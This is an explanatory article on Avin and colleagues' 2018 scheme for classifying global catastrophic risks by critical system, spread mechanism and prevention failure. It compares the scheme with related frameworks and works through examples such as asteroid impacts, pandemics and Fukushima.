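# Avin et al.'s classification of global catastrophic risks by critical system, spread mechanism and prevention failure

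## What the classification is for and where it came from

Avin et al.'s classification of global catastrophic risks is a scheme for describing how a disaster could harm most of humanity. *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, a 2018 paper by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, proposed breaking each scenario, such as an asteroid impact or a pandemic, into three components: a critical system that breaks, a mechanism that spreads the threat or the failure around the world, and a human failure to prevent or limit the harm. A critical system is any system or process, such as the global food system, that could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form if disturbed beyond a limit called its safety boundary. One scenario may involve several systems, mechanisms and failures.

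The classification is mainly useful for comparing risks. Two disasters with unrelated causes may break the same critical system or spread in the same way, so one precaution may protect against both. The scheme contains no probabilities and does not rank the risks.

### Global catastrophic risk and existential risk

Researchers agree on the rough scale of a global catastrophe but disagree about the threshold. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković popularized the term "global catastrophic risk" with an edited book in 2008. They defined it as a risk of serious damage to human well-being worldwide, and counted 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss as a catastrophe. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation raised the threshold to the death of at least 10% of humanity. That figure is arbitrary but has become the usual shorthand, according to *Existential Risk and Global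 Catastrophic Risk*, Sundaram and Mani's 2025 review for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council.

The choice of threshold decides which past events count. COVID-19 killed about 7 million people by one count and 20 million by the upper estimates, so it may be a global catastrophe by the 2008 threshold but is far below the 10% threshold. Even the 1918 influenza pandemic falls short of 10%, since the highest estimate of its death toll, 100 million, is 5.4% of the people then alive.

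In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) set the threshold higher still. They define a global catastrophe as the loss of 25% of the world's population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. They use 10% as the threshold for what they call global decimation risk, because a 25% loss, unlike a 10% loss, has no precedent. They concede that both numbers are partly arbitrary. In a world of some 8 billion people, 10% is about 800 million deaths and 25% is about 2 billion.

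Avin and colleagues give no percentage. They refer to severe scenarios that could kill a significant portion of humanity and leave the survivors at greater risk. Their scheme works the same way under either threshold. Seven years later, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the six authors, wrote in *Extinction of the human species* (2025) that global catastrophic risks "lack a single crisp definition".

Existential risk is the narrower term. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), applied it to any risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically cut its potential. The difference is whether humanity recovers. A plague that killed a third of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. A worldwide dictatorship that never ended might qualify as existential with far fewer deaths. Most writers treat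 existential risks as the extreme end of global catastrophic risks. Kemp and colleagues object that applying Bostrom's definition requires first settling what humanity's long-term potential is, which is a question about values, and they consider the definition a poor foundation for scientific work.

### Earlier ways of sorting the risks

The simplest approach was to make a list. Alexey Turchin's 2015 "roadmap" of threats listed 100 doomsday scenarios. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 also lists threats, namely severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies, on criteria that Sundaram and Mani call unclear. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord also attached a probability to each entry, such as 1 in 30 for an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic within a century. Sundaram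 and Mani point out that such a figure comes with no account of how a pandemic would cause extinction, or of what else would have to fail along the way. Readers also can't tell from a list whether it is complete, or whether two of its entries exploit the same weakness.

Most research before 2018 traced a causal path from one event to mass death. In a typical account, nuclear war starts firestorms, the fires send soot into the stratosphere, and famine follows. Such an account explains more than a list of hazards does, but it covers only one path, usually within one discipline. A researcher who starts with nuclear war has little reason to notice that a large volcanic eruption can also darken the sky. These accounts also tend to leave out the people and institutions that might have interrupted the sequence.

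Bostrom sorted existential risks by how they end. He began with scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and defined existential risks as those both global and terminal. He then divided them into four classes:

- **Bangs** are sudden disasters, accidental or deliberate, that extinguish intelligent life. His examples include the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, an engineered virus and an asteroid impact.
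- **Crunches** leave humanity alive but permanently unable to reach "posthumanity", his word for a later stage in which technology has radically transformed human beings. Exhausted resources could cause one, and so could a world government that froze technical progress.
- **Shrieks** are futures in which some form of posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, for instance because one mind copied onto a computer has taken control of the world.
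- **Whimpers** are slow and irreversible declines of a posthuman civilisation, such as the gradual erosion of the things people value under evolutionary pressure.

These classes suit Bostrom's question of how much of the future humanity stands to lose, but they are much less help in deciding what to protect. An asteroid impact and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in are both bangs, yet no defence could work against both. Nuclear war belongs to two classes, because Bostrom lists it as a bang but observes that survivors might never rebuild, which would make it a crunch. Sundaram and Mani note more generally that classes of this sort describe an end-state, while prevention depends on knowing the path to it.

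Disaster researchers had meanwhile been dividing risk into components. A hazard is the source of harm, a vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do damage, and exposure is the contact between the two. In an example from Kemp and colleagues, a cyclone destroys a region's electrical infrastructure shortly before a deadly heat wave. The heat is the hazard, the lack of power is a vulnerability, and the people living in the region are exposed. Kemp and colleagues add response as a fourth component, because people's reactions to a danger can reduce the harm or make it worse.

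*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) traces a shift from studying large hazards separately towards this fuller breakdown. The 2018 classification is part of that shift, although its components match the older terms only loosely. A critical system is where vulnerability lies, a spread mechanism produces exposure on a world scale, and a failure of prevention or mitigation is a failed response. The hazard has no component of its own. Asteroids, volcanoes and warheads have little in common as hazards, and the scheme focuses on where their effects meet.

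### The paper and its aims

Shahar Avin, Bonnie Wintle, Julius Weitzdörfer, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, William Sutherland and Martin Rees wrote *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a University of Cambridge institute that studies threats to humanity's survival. They came from different fields. Avin trained in the philosophy of science and Weitzdörfer in law, Sutherland is a professor of conservation biology, and Rees is an astrophysicist who published *Our Final Hour*, a book on the dangers of the century, in 2003. According to the centre's summary of the paper, they presented the work at its 2016 conference on catastrophic risk, and it later appeared in a special issue of *Futures* edited by Adrian Currie. They submitted the manuscript on 26 May 2017, and the journal accepted it on 12 February 2018.

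Avin and colleagues saw good progress on individual scenarios but no method for combining them into one view across disciplines. They had three aims. The first was to show how many sciences bear on global catastrophe, and the mix of authors fits that aim. No critical system belongs to just one discipline. They hoped an index of the relevant fields would help a government quickly assemble a team as a new danger unfolded.

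Avin et al. also wanted to show what scenarios have in common, since a shared feature can change what is worth funding. An asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption and a nuclear war could each cut the sunlight that crops need. Research on food that grows without much sun therefore looks more valuable to someone considering all three than to a specialist in any one. They caution that relevance to several risks does not by itself make a measure a priority, because probability, effectiveness and cost still matter.

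Their remaining aim was to find gaps in knowledge. A researcher with separate lists of systems, spread mechanisms and failures can combine them in ways that nobody has examined and ask whether any combination is dangerous. Avin and colleagues admit that even an exhaustive search would not guarantee against "black swans", the events that no one foresaw. According to a note to the 2024 reprint of their paper, the approach has provided a framework for much of the research at their own centre.

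### Planetary boundaries and the Sendai Framework

Avin et al. built on research into planetary boundaries to identify the critical systems. In *Planetary Boundaries* (2009), Rockström, Steffen and colleagues looked for the natural processes that keep the Earth in the fairly stable condition of the past 10,000 years, when agriculture and complex societies developed. They identified nine areas of concern: climate change, ocean acidification, loss of stratospheric ozone, the nitrogen and phosphorus cycles, freshwater use, land use, loss of biodiversity, airborne particles and chemical pollution. Together, the limits in these areas define a "safe operating space" for humanity.

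Rockström and colleagues distinguish a threshold, the point at which a natural system changes abruptly, from a boundary, a value that people choose at what they judge a safe distance from danger. For carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, the researchers placed the zone of uncertainty between 350 and 550 parts per million and set the boundary at the cautious end, 350. For processes with no known global threshold, such as land use, they based the boundary on the damage that many local changes could add up to.

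In 2009 Rockström and colleagues estimated that humanity had already crossed three of the nine boundaries, those for climate, biodiversity and nitrogen. Will Steffen and colleagues revised the framework in 2015, when the count stood at four, according to *Ecology, ethology, and evolution in the Anthropocene*. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research puts it at seven in its Planetary Health Check (2026). None of these crossings has yet caused a global catastrophe in the sense of killing 10% or 25% of humanity. They still could, because the boundaries are designed as early warnings and damage can lag far behind its cause. But crossing a planetary boundary is not the same as a critical system failing.

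Avin and colleagues adopted the idea of life-support systems with limits and included many of the planetary processes among their critical systems. They also applied the idea beyond the environment, to the workings of the human body and to technological systems such as food supply and health care. Their scheme uses the concept of a safety boundary but gives no numerical values, because they left it to later work with other scientists to set safe limits for each system.

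Planetary boundaries research is much less useful for explaining why people fail to act, so Avin et al. turned to the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, an agreement that 187 UN member states adopted in 2015. They valued its international reach and its attention to the human factors that make a society resilient or vulnerable during a disaster. Following its example, they looked for weak points in the world's arrangements for prevention, from individual judgement up to cooperation between states.

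Avin and colleagues also thought the Sendai Framework insufficient for their purpose. By their account, it was drafted with natural disasters in mind, and they considered complex, human-made risks far more likely to cause a severe global catastrophe. Ordinary disaster policy relies heavily on recovery and compensation, and even the newer principle of "building back better" assumes time to react and a second chance. Bostrom had made much the same point in 2002, when he argued that nobody can manage existential risks by trial and error. Avin and colleagues name no comparable model for the remaining component, the spread mechanisms.

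### The asteroid example

Avin and colleagues introduce their classification with the example of an asteroid impact, which Bostrom had classed as a "bang". Bostrom thought an object would probably need to be more than 1 kilometre across to cause human extinction, and more likely 3 to 10, and he estimated that one of at least 1 kilometre hits the Earth about once every half a million years. These figures describe the hazard itself, whereas Avin and colleagues ask what else must go wrong before an impact becomes a global catastrophe.

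Humanity must first lack the technology to deflect the object, which is the failure of prevention or mitigation. The collision devastates only one region, but the atmosphere then spreads dust from the impact around the planet, which is the global spread mechanism. If the dust blocks sunlight for long enough, harvests fail on a scale that people cannot make up for, and the global food system, which is the critical system in this case, breaks down.

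Each step is a separate place to intervene. A space agency with enough warning might push the asteroid off course. Nobody can do much about dust once it is in the upper atmosphere, so the next chance to intervene is in the food system, where stores or crops that need little light could keep people alive through the dark years. A society without them has failed at mitigation a second time, after failing to deflect the asteroid.

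## Critical systems and the ways their failure spreads

The food system, which breaks down in the asteroid example, is one of many systems that Avin and colleagues consider critical. Their definition is broad because it includes systems that humanity needs to survive "in its current form", even if a smaller population could manage without them. Losing electricity would not end the species, since people lived without it for nearly all of history, but some 8 billion people could not live the way medieval farmers did.

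### The seven groups of systems

Avin and colleagues sort critical systems into seven groups, from the physical conditions for life up to human technology and institutions. In the table below, the water cycle, food supply, health care and utilities are their examples, and the others are added as illustrations.

| Group | Example | How a failure could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Temperature at the Earth's surface | Heat or cold exceeds what people and crops can stand |
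| Biogeochemical | The global water cycle | Rain stops falling where people grow food |
| Cellular | The repair of DNA | Radiation damages cells faster than they can mend |
| Anatomical | The lungs | A new disease stops people from breathing |
| Whole organism | Reproduction | Widespread infertility shrinks the population |
| Ecological | Pollination | Crops fail because the insects that pollinate them have died out |
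| Sociotechnological | Food supply, health care, utilities | Cities run out of food, medicine or clean water |

Higher-level systems rely on lower-level ones. A hospital needs doctors, doctors need working lungs, and lungs need working cells. Lower-level systems are therefore directly tied to survival and usually have no substitute; for example, a health service could not make up for a planet too hot to live on.

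Higher-level systems keep the population at its present size and help it recover from shocks. Their failure often kills indirectly, as when a long power cut stops water pumps, refrigerators and hospital equipment. Avin and colleagues add that a long loss of utilities or social unrest following a severe disturbance at this level could cause more harm than the disturbance itself. The order of the levels thus roughly indicates how a failure would kill and how much room people would have to improvise.

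Damage can travel down the hierarchy of critical systems as well as up, so the hierarchy does not predict the order in which systems would fail. Power stations belong to the highest level, yet their emissions alter the carbon cycle near the bottom. Plants and plankton, at the ecological level, produce the oxygen that cells need.

The groups also overlap. Avin and colleagues aimed for a complete list with as little overlap as possible, but they concede that ocean acidity, for instance, is hard to separate from the water, carbon and sulphur cycles. The sea becomes more acidic as it absorbs carbon dioxide, so one disturbance affects two entries on the list. A count of the critical systems a disaster threatens may therefore include the same damage twice.

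Avin and colleagues suggest that historians and archaeologists could find further critical systems, and the links between them, by studying past collapses. They say that on Easter Island, for example, the islanders cut down too many palms to make canoes, and that the damage to the ecosystem then caused their food supply and society to collapse.

Later evidence contradicts the end of that story. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that the genomes of 15 past islanders show no sign of a population crash in the 1600s, when the collapse supposedly took place. Dylan Davis and colleagues, writing in *Science Advances* the same year, mapped the island's rock gardens from satellite images and estimated that they could have fed only a few thousand people. There was probably never a large population to collapse. The island did lose its palms, but the islanders went on farming.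 The example still shows that the failure of one system does not prove that the next one will fail too.

### Why spread is a separate component

Most failures of a critical system stay local. If drought ruins one region's harvest, people there may go hungry, but other regions can still grow food and sell it to them. Avin and colleagues note that such a regional crop failure falls far short of a global catastrophe. To become one, it would need some mechanism that spreads it to most of humanity.

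A critical system can fail globally in two ways. The threat itself may spread, as when dust darkens every growing region at once. Or the failure may spread from one place to the next, for example if countries respond to a poor harvest by banning food exports, leaving importing countries short. The distinction matters for prevention because open trade would help against export bans but much less against dust, when no region would have a normal harvest to sell.

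*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a disaster for civilisation, cautions that a failure in one system does not necessarily spread to the systems connected to it. Spare infrastructure, alternative suppliers, emergency institutions and fallback procedures can contain a disturbance. A local problem becomes systemic only when the connections transmit it and these barriers fail. A global network is therefore a possible route for a catastrophe, but anyone who claims that a failure would spread through it must explain why the barriers would not stop it.

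### The three groups of spread mechanisms

**Natural global-scale mechanisms** spread harm without human involvement. Some astronomical objects or events are large enough to affect the whole planet directly. Moving air and water can also carry dust and toxins far from their source. People can do little to block these routes, so they have to either prevent the release or protect the system it would harm.

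**Anthropogenic networks** are connections that people have built, such as air travel and the internet. Avin and colleagues describe a cyber attack that moves through such networks at the speed of digital communication. It shuts down health and security systems and disrupts mines and power plants, reducing the supply of raw materials and electricity.

Networks can also spread the means of causing a catastrophe, even though the damage itself need not spread through them. Online forums and cheap equipment give more people access to designs and techniques, including those of do-it-yourself biology. One of these people might then release a home-made pathogen, by accident or on purpose. Similarly, a country might attempt geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, without the agreement of others.

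**Replicators** spread by being copied. They may be biological, like a bacterium, or digital, like a computer worm. Avin and colleagues also include cultural replicators, such as ideologies and viral videos, which encourage people to pass them on. Copying can let a threat grow much larger without weakening. A virus can be as dangerous in its millionth victim as in its first, whereas a cloud of poison thins out as it drifts.

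Spread mechanisms often combine. When an infected passenger boards a plane, a biological replicator enters an anthropogenic network. The plane carries the virus quickly to a new place, where it continues to replicate. In the 14th century the Black Death took several years to cross Europe by ship and on foot, a distance that a passenger now covers in hours. Replicators can also spread by natural routes, as in Avin and colleagues' hypothetical example of a virus that infects several species of fish and travels on ocean currents.

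These combinations point to a flaw in the grouping. A replicator spreads, while a network or an ocean current is a route along which things spread. Every replicator needs a route, so it will nearly always fall into two groups. For example, Avin and colleagues place the natural pandemic under biological replicators but say that human networks and dispersal through air and water also affect it. This overlap does no harm in a description of a single disaster, but it gives some scenarios more places than others in a table that counts entries.

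A hazard can also reach everyone without doing serious harm, since a common cold can travel as far as a deadly influenza. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, by Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, puts more weight on amplification, in which a hazard and a vulnerability interact to increase the harm. The 2018 scheme has no separate category for amplification, so a researcher has to infer it from the critical systems and prevention failures.

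### How to read the two tables

Avin and colleagues arranged critical systems and spread mechanisms in a grid, in which each cell represents the worldwide failure of one system through one mechanism. They filled in the grid twice, first with scenarios and then with strategies for reducing risk.

The scenario table uses a letter for each of eight hypothetical disasters:

- a: the impact of an asteroid
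- v: a super-eruption of a volcano
- n: nuclear war
- p: a pandemic of natural origin
- b: a pathogen that people have engineered
- e: the collapse of ecosystems
- w: artificial intelligence used as a weapon
- g: "termination shock" from geoengineering, the rapid warming that could follow if people suddenly stopped cooling the planet artificially

A letter in a cell means the scenario is likely to undermine that system through that mechanism. For example, the pandemic's "p" appears in the cell for anatomical systems and biological replicators, because a pathogen attacks the body and spreads by copying itself.

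The strategy table uses a letter for each of six measures: asteroid deflection (A), digital resilience (D), food production without photosynthesis (F), limits on human contact during a pandemic (L), nuclear disarmament (N) and restrictions on the spread of risky technologies (R). Both tables use colour to show how many letters each cell contains.

| Letters in the cell | Scenario table | Strategy table |
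|---|---|---|
| None | Grey: no likely disruption | Grey: no strategy addresses it |
| One | Light pink | Light green |
| Two | Dark pink | Green |
| Three or more | Red | Dark green |

A reader can compare the scenario table with the strategy table to look for unprotected systems. A cell that is red in the first and grey in the second would mark a failure that several disasters could cause and none of the six measures addresses. But Avin and colleagues shortened both tables by leaving out systems with the same pattern of entries as another system, so a single line may stand for several systems, and the size of a red area has no meaning.

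The entries illustrate a method and do not come from a rigorous risk analysis. Avin and colleagues chose familiar, plausible scenarios covering both natural and human causes, and they describe the selection as far from comprehensive. The tables also leave out failures of prevention and mitigation, which would have required a third dimension. Avin and colleagues wanted experts on each system, mechanism and type of prevention to take over the work by writing short summaries of the evidence, which a group of editors would keep consistent in a central repository. They modeled this plan on the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* and the *Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law*.

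### Food without sunlight

The main example of a shared danger is the loss of sunlight after an asteroid impact, a super-eruption or a nuclear war. Dust, sulphur haze or soot from these events can stay high in the atmosphere long enough to ruin harvests around the world. In the classification, all three scenarios break the same critical system, food supply, through the same mechanism, dispersal by air.

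Three of the six strategies could reduce this danger. Asteroid deflection and disarmament each remove one cause, but neither would help against a volcano, and nobody knows how to stop a super-eruption. Food production that does not depend on photosynthesis could help in all three cases. Avin and colleagues refer to *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, a 2015 book by David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, whose proposals include growing mushrooms on dead wood and raising edible bacteria on natural gas.

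Some invented numbers show why it matters that the cases are considered together. Suppose that each of the three disasters has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this century and would starve 2 billion people. Suppose also that alternative foods would save half of them, while a deflection system would reliably prevent the asteroid impact. The expected number of lives saved is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the deaths it would cause and by the share of those deaths that the measure prevents:

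- Deflection, asteroids only: 0.001 × 2 billion × 1 = 2 million
- Alternative foods, asteroids only: 0.001 × 2 billion × 0.5 = 1 million
- Alternative foods, all three disasters: 3 × 1 million = 3 million

A specialist in asteroids would prefer deflection, but someone responsible for all three risks would prefer alternative food if the two cost the same. In this way the classification can change a decision, although Avin and colleagues add that the case for alternative food does not rule out spending on deflection or disarmament.

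The result depends on the numbers, though. If alternative foods saved only a fifth of the people at risk, the total for all three disasters would fall to 1.2 million and deflection would again rank higher. The foods would probably not work equally well in each disaster. After a nuclear war, the countries that had to produce and ship them might have lost their ports, factories and governments. Warning times could also differ, from years for an asteroid on a known course to none for a war. A food programme would therefore have to plan for each disaster separately, even though all three share a mechanism.

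### Setting priorities

In its summary of the 2018 paper by Avin and colleagues, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk presents the classification as a way to find "convergent risk factors that merit prioritisation". Besides food, Avin and colleagues name three problems that a range of threats could raise: how to control the proliferation of dangerous technologies, how society would function if people had to avoid contact during a pandemic, and how to protect critical digital systems from error and malice. The second became a practical problem in 2020, when governments around the world restricted human contact to slow COVID-19.

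The tables are useful for finding such problems to study, but they are a poor guide to which should come first, because a cell's colour depends only on the number of letters in it. For example, a red cell might contain three scenarios, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance this century, while a light pink cell contains one with a 1 in 100 chance. If each disaster would kill a billion people, the expected death toll is 300,000 for the red cell and 10 million for the pink one, more than 30 times as many.

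Avin and colleagues warn against inferring priorities from such overlaps. They treat the overlaps as a reason to carry out a full analysis across the risks, but the tables contain none of the figures required for that analysis.

The number of letters in a cell also depends on how finely the scenarios are divided, and the scheme has no rule for this. Avin and colleagues list natural pandemics and bioengineered pathogens separately, so a system that disease can undermine may receive two letters. Combining them into one "pandemic" scenario would make that cell paler without changing the danger, and splitting nuclear war into accidental and deliberate war would make other cells darker.

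The strategy table has a similar weakness. A dark green cell can overstate how well protected we are, because its three strategies may all be weak or may each address a different cause. For example, asteroid deflection, nuclear disarmament and alternative foods all address the loss of food to darkened skies, but only alternative foods would help after a super-eruption.

### Searching for neglected combinations

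A researcher can look for unstudied dangers by picking any cell of the grid and asking whether something could push that system past its limit, whether the mechanism could spread the failure to most of humanity, and what would stop it. The fish virus, for example, combines a replicator, ocean currents and marine ecosystems, and is not among the eight scenarios in the table. To become a global catastrophe, it would also have to destroy more food than people could replace from land, which seems unlikely because most of the world's food comes from farming. A negative answer is still useful because researchers learn at which step the scenario fails.

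A cell is grey if none of the eight chosen scenarios is likely to cause that failure. Grey cells are the obvious place for researchers to start, but they can't tell from the colour alone whether a cell is safe or just unexplored, because Avin and colleagues chose the scenarios partly for their familiarity.

The number of possibilities is also large, because a scenario may involve several systems and several mechanisms at once. A small team could go through the 21 pairs of one system group and one mechanism group in a few days. Allowing any number of the seven system groups (127 choices) and any number of the three mechanism groups (7 choices) gives 889 combinations, before counting the individual systems within each group. Most of these will be implausible, and the scheme has no method for discarding them quickly. Avin and colleagues suggest pairing it with horizon scanning, a structured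 search for early signs of change, so that new discoveries and technologies can help identify which combinations to examine.

Searching the classification one cell at a time also tends to miss cascades. For example, a computer worm could disable the power grid, which would stop water treatment, and dirty water would then spread disease. Each step can have its own cell, but the cells don't show how the steps are linked or in what order they occur. The hierarchy of critical systems helps somewhat, since it indicates which systems rely on which others. A researcher would still have to trace each connection and check whether a backup generator, a spare supplier or a competent engineer would have broken the chain there.

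## Failures of prevention and mitigation

The scenario and strategy tables leave out the people who might fail to stop a catastrophe. The same virus, attacking the lungs and spreading by copying itself, could have a very different death toll depending on whether health officials notice it within a week or ignore it for three months. Avin and colleagues therefore made failures of prevention and mitigation the third component of their classification.

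Critical systems and spread mechanisms are studied mostly by natural scientists and engineers, but explaining a failure of prevention or mitigation, such as a government ignoring a warning, also requires psychology, economics, law or political science.

People are better organised against some risks than others. In 2018 Avin et al. noted that the World Health Organization, an active research community and a body of technical knowledge already existed for dealing with natural pandemics, while institutions for managing the risks of emerging technologies were only beginning to form. The spread of COVID-19 two years later showed that even established institutions can fail to contain an outbreak.

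"Failure" here covers both what people neglected to do and what they were unable to do, without distinguishing between the two. For example, the inability to deflect an asteroid counts as a failure even if nobody could have built the technology in time.

### The four levels

Avin and colleagues sort the human factors into four levels, from individuals to relations between institutions. Beard and Torres list the factors at each level in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024).

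| Level | Factors | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Cognitive biases, empowerment, motivation, values | A minister ignores a danger that is unlikely to arrive before the next election |
| Interpersonal | Communication, conflict resolution, connection, trust | A technician hides a mistake from a supervisor |
| Institutional | Adaptability, decision making, ethics, resources | A laboratory has too few staff to carry out its safety checks |
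| Beyond institutional | Coordination, diversity, good governance, representation | Countries cannot agree on who should pay for disease monitoring |

One cause can operate at several levels. For example, Avin and colleagues say that short-term thinking distorts the judgement of both individuals and institutions. Unresolved political conflicts and rival ideas of justice make it harder for institutions and states to cooperate and share costs. Avin and colleagues did not try to make this list complete or keep its entries separate, although they had tried to do both for the critical systems.

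Most of the entries are also neutral factors, so an analyst has to decide what would count as a failure. Too little trust, for example, may stop a technician from reporting an accident, while too much may stop colleagues from questioning a bad decision.

### Fukushima

Avin and colleagues' main example is a disaster smaller than a global catastrophe. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan and knocked out its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Engineers call this a "natech" disaster, a technological accident set off by a natural event.

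The human failures occurred at several levels. At the institutional level, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting nuclear power, which gave them a reason to avoid making costly demands on the industry. People moved between the regulator and the industry, so inspectors were often close to the people they inspected. Groupthink, the tendency of a close group to suppress doubts, made matters worse at the individual and interpersonal levels. Law and politics had given the authorities both roles, and a single safety inspector could not have changed that.

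Avin et al. say that this arrangement was "destined" to produce conflicts of interest and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. One accident is not enough evidence that these were inevitable, and an independent regulator might also have underestimated the tsunami. But the case shows why retraining the plant's operators would not have been enough.

The Fukushima accident is less useful as a guide to global catastrophe because Japan was able to learn from it, and set up a separate nuclear regulator in 2012. The worst catastrophes may leave no chance to learn afterwards, so institutions would have to correct their faults before a disaster exposed them.

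### Two origins of the same pandemic

Avin and colleagues use a pandemic to show what the first two components leave out. In one version, a government spends too little on monitoring animals for disease, and an animal virus infects people before anyone notices it. In another, a virus accidentally escapes from a research laboratory. The two viruses could attack the same organs and spread through the same airports, so the pandemics would have the same entries in the scenario table.

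A pandemic virus that escapes from a laboratory and one that passes from animals to people call for different prevention policies. Testing livestock would do little to prevent the laboratory accident, and better laboratory training would do nothing about the animal virus. The origin matters less once the virus is spreading among people, because both cases then largely call for the same response, such as vaccines and limits on contact.

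The laboratory accident can involve failures at several levels, from the individual to the international. Suppose a technician spills a sample, which is a failure of skill, and decides the spill is too minor to report, which is a failure of risk perception. The technician is tired because the laboratory is understaffed, and its managers reward fast results more than careful work. No outside inspector has noticed, because international monitoring is limited and nobody enforces the rules.

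An investigator who blamed only the technician would recommend more training, but the next technician would still work the same long shifts. Hiring more staff would solve that problem in one laboratory, but others would remain unsafe without outside checks. In this example, Avin and colleagues name individual, institutional and international failures but no interpersonal ones, such as a supervisor punishing people for admitting mistakes.

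Sundaram and Mani cite a study by Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes, which found that international law covers several catastrophic hazards but often lacks clear means of enforcement. The main agreement for biology is the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. It bans biological weapons, so an accident during legitimate research would not in itself violate it.

### The missing table and the proposed repository

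Avin et al. did not draw a table that included human failures, because such a table would have to split each scenario into much narrower ones. The single letter for a natural pandemic would become one entry for poor veterinary surveillance, another for a laboratory accident, and more for each combination of errors that could lead to either.

Combining the 21 pairs of system and mechanism groups with the four levels makes 84 cells, and using the 16 factors instead of the levels makes 336. The laboratory accident would appear in many of these cells, since it involves failures at several levels. The entries would also go out of date whenever a laboratory hired staff or a country changed its laws.

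Avin and colleagues still thought the expanded table was worth making because it could show that one kind of failure contributes to many risks. A remedy for that failure, such as better tools for communicating risk, might then help with all of them. They hoped the table would develop from their proposed repository of expert summaries. Each summary would be written in language clear to outsiders and direct readers to the underlying research. Contributors would receive credit, and regular updates would cover new findings and technologies.

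The repository would also show which disciplines are needed for each risk. For the laboratory pandemic, understanding the critical systems requires medicine, and understanding the spread mechanisms requires epidemiology and transport research. Understanding the human failures also requires psychology, international law and the study of organisations, so a government that consulted only virologists would miss much of the relevant expertise.

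Nobody appears to have built the repository as planned. The 2024 reprint of Avin et al.'s paper still presents it as a proposal, but this is weak evidence because the text is unchanged. Sundaram and Mani's 2025 review covers the field's institutions and describes a network connecting researchers with policymakers, but mentions no such repository.

The closest equivalent is probably a "living bibliography" that Gorm Shackelford and colleagues, several of whom had co-written the 2018 paper, described in *Futures* in 2020. It uses volunteers and machine learning to find relevant publications, but it does not provide expert summaries or link each risk to the failures behind it.

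### Vulnerabilities and exposures

Other researchers gave human behaviour a different place in their schemes. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argued that humanity could end through slow, undramatic decline as well as through a spectacular disaster. The three scholars of law and policy at the University of Copenhagen describe existential risk with a formula:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

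The formula's three terms come from disaster research. The formula is a way of organising ideas, since its terms have no assigned units or values. Its main point is that even a modest hazard could destroy a sufficiently fragile civilisation.

Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities into four types, three of which correspond to legal ideas of fault:

- **Ontological** vulnerabilities come with being human, such as the need for food, water and air.
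- **Passive** vulnerabilities result from omission. No one has built a warning system for supervolcanoes, for example.
- **Active** vulnerabilities result from negligence, as when countries come to depend on a few staple crops that one disease could destroy.
- **Intentional** vulnerabilities are ones that people knowingly maintain. A spy agency may leave a flaw in widely used software so that it can exploit the flaw later.

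They further divide the passive and active types into built, institutional and cultural vulnerabilities. They classify exposures similarly, by whether people create them indirectly, directly or on purpose.

In the intentional type of failure, a danger persists because people accept it in return for something else. Liu et al. give the example of nuclear forces that are ready to launch on warning of an attack. This posture raises the chance of an accidental war, but governments keep it because they believe it strengthens deterrence. Better information would not remove such a danger if the government already understood it.

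Liu and colleagues admit that the line between passive and active institutional vulnerability is thin. Their evidence that small shocks can be fatal comes largely from the collapse of past civilisations, none of which caused human extinction. They argue that today's societies are so closely connected that a collapse might no longer stay in one region. That is a reason to study the possibility, but it doesn't show how likely extinction would be.

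Later accounts disagree on whether the scheme by Liu et al. or the one by Avin et al. came first. Sundaram and Mani describe Liu et al. first and write that Avin et al. took the approach further, whereas Beard and Torres call the scheme by Avin et al. the first of its kind. The publication dates support Beard and Torres, since the paper by Avin et al. appeared on 23 February 2018 and the one by Liu et al. on 22 April, in the same special issue of *Futures*. Liu et al. also cite Avin et al., who do not cite them.

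Avin et al. and Liu et al. probably developed their schemes in parallel. Both groups presented their work at the same Cambridge conference in 2016, and Liu et al. cite Avin et al. only for the general argument that research should look beyond single causal paths.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), begin with the ways people could stop a disaster. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction. They then sort each risk by how it gets through each layer:

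| Layer | Question | Classes of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | How does it start? | Natural, unseen, accident, malicious, latent, commons, conflict |
| Response | How does it become global? | Large from the outset, leverage (a few big steps), cascading (many smaller steps) |
| Resilience | How does it cause extinction? | Ubiquity (it is everywhere), vector (people carry it), agency (someone hunts down survivors), habitat, capability |

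Unseen and latent risks both come from people who do not know of the danger, but an unseen risk comes from a small group and a latent risk from a large population. In a commons risk, many people know about the harm but fail to cooperate to stop it. Habitat risks ruin the environment that people depend on, and capability risks destroy an ability that society needs in the long run.

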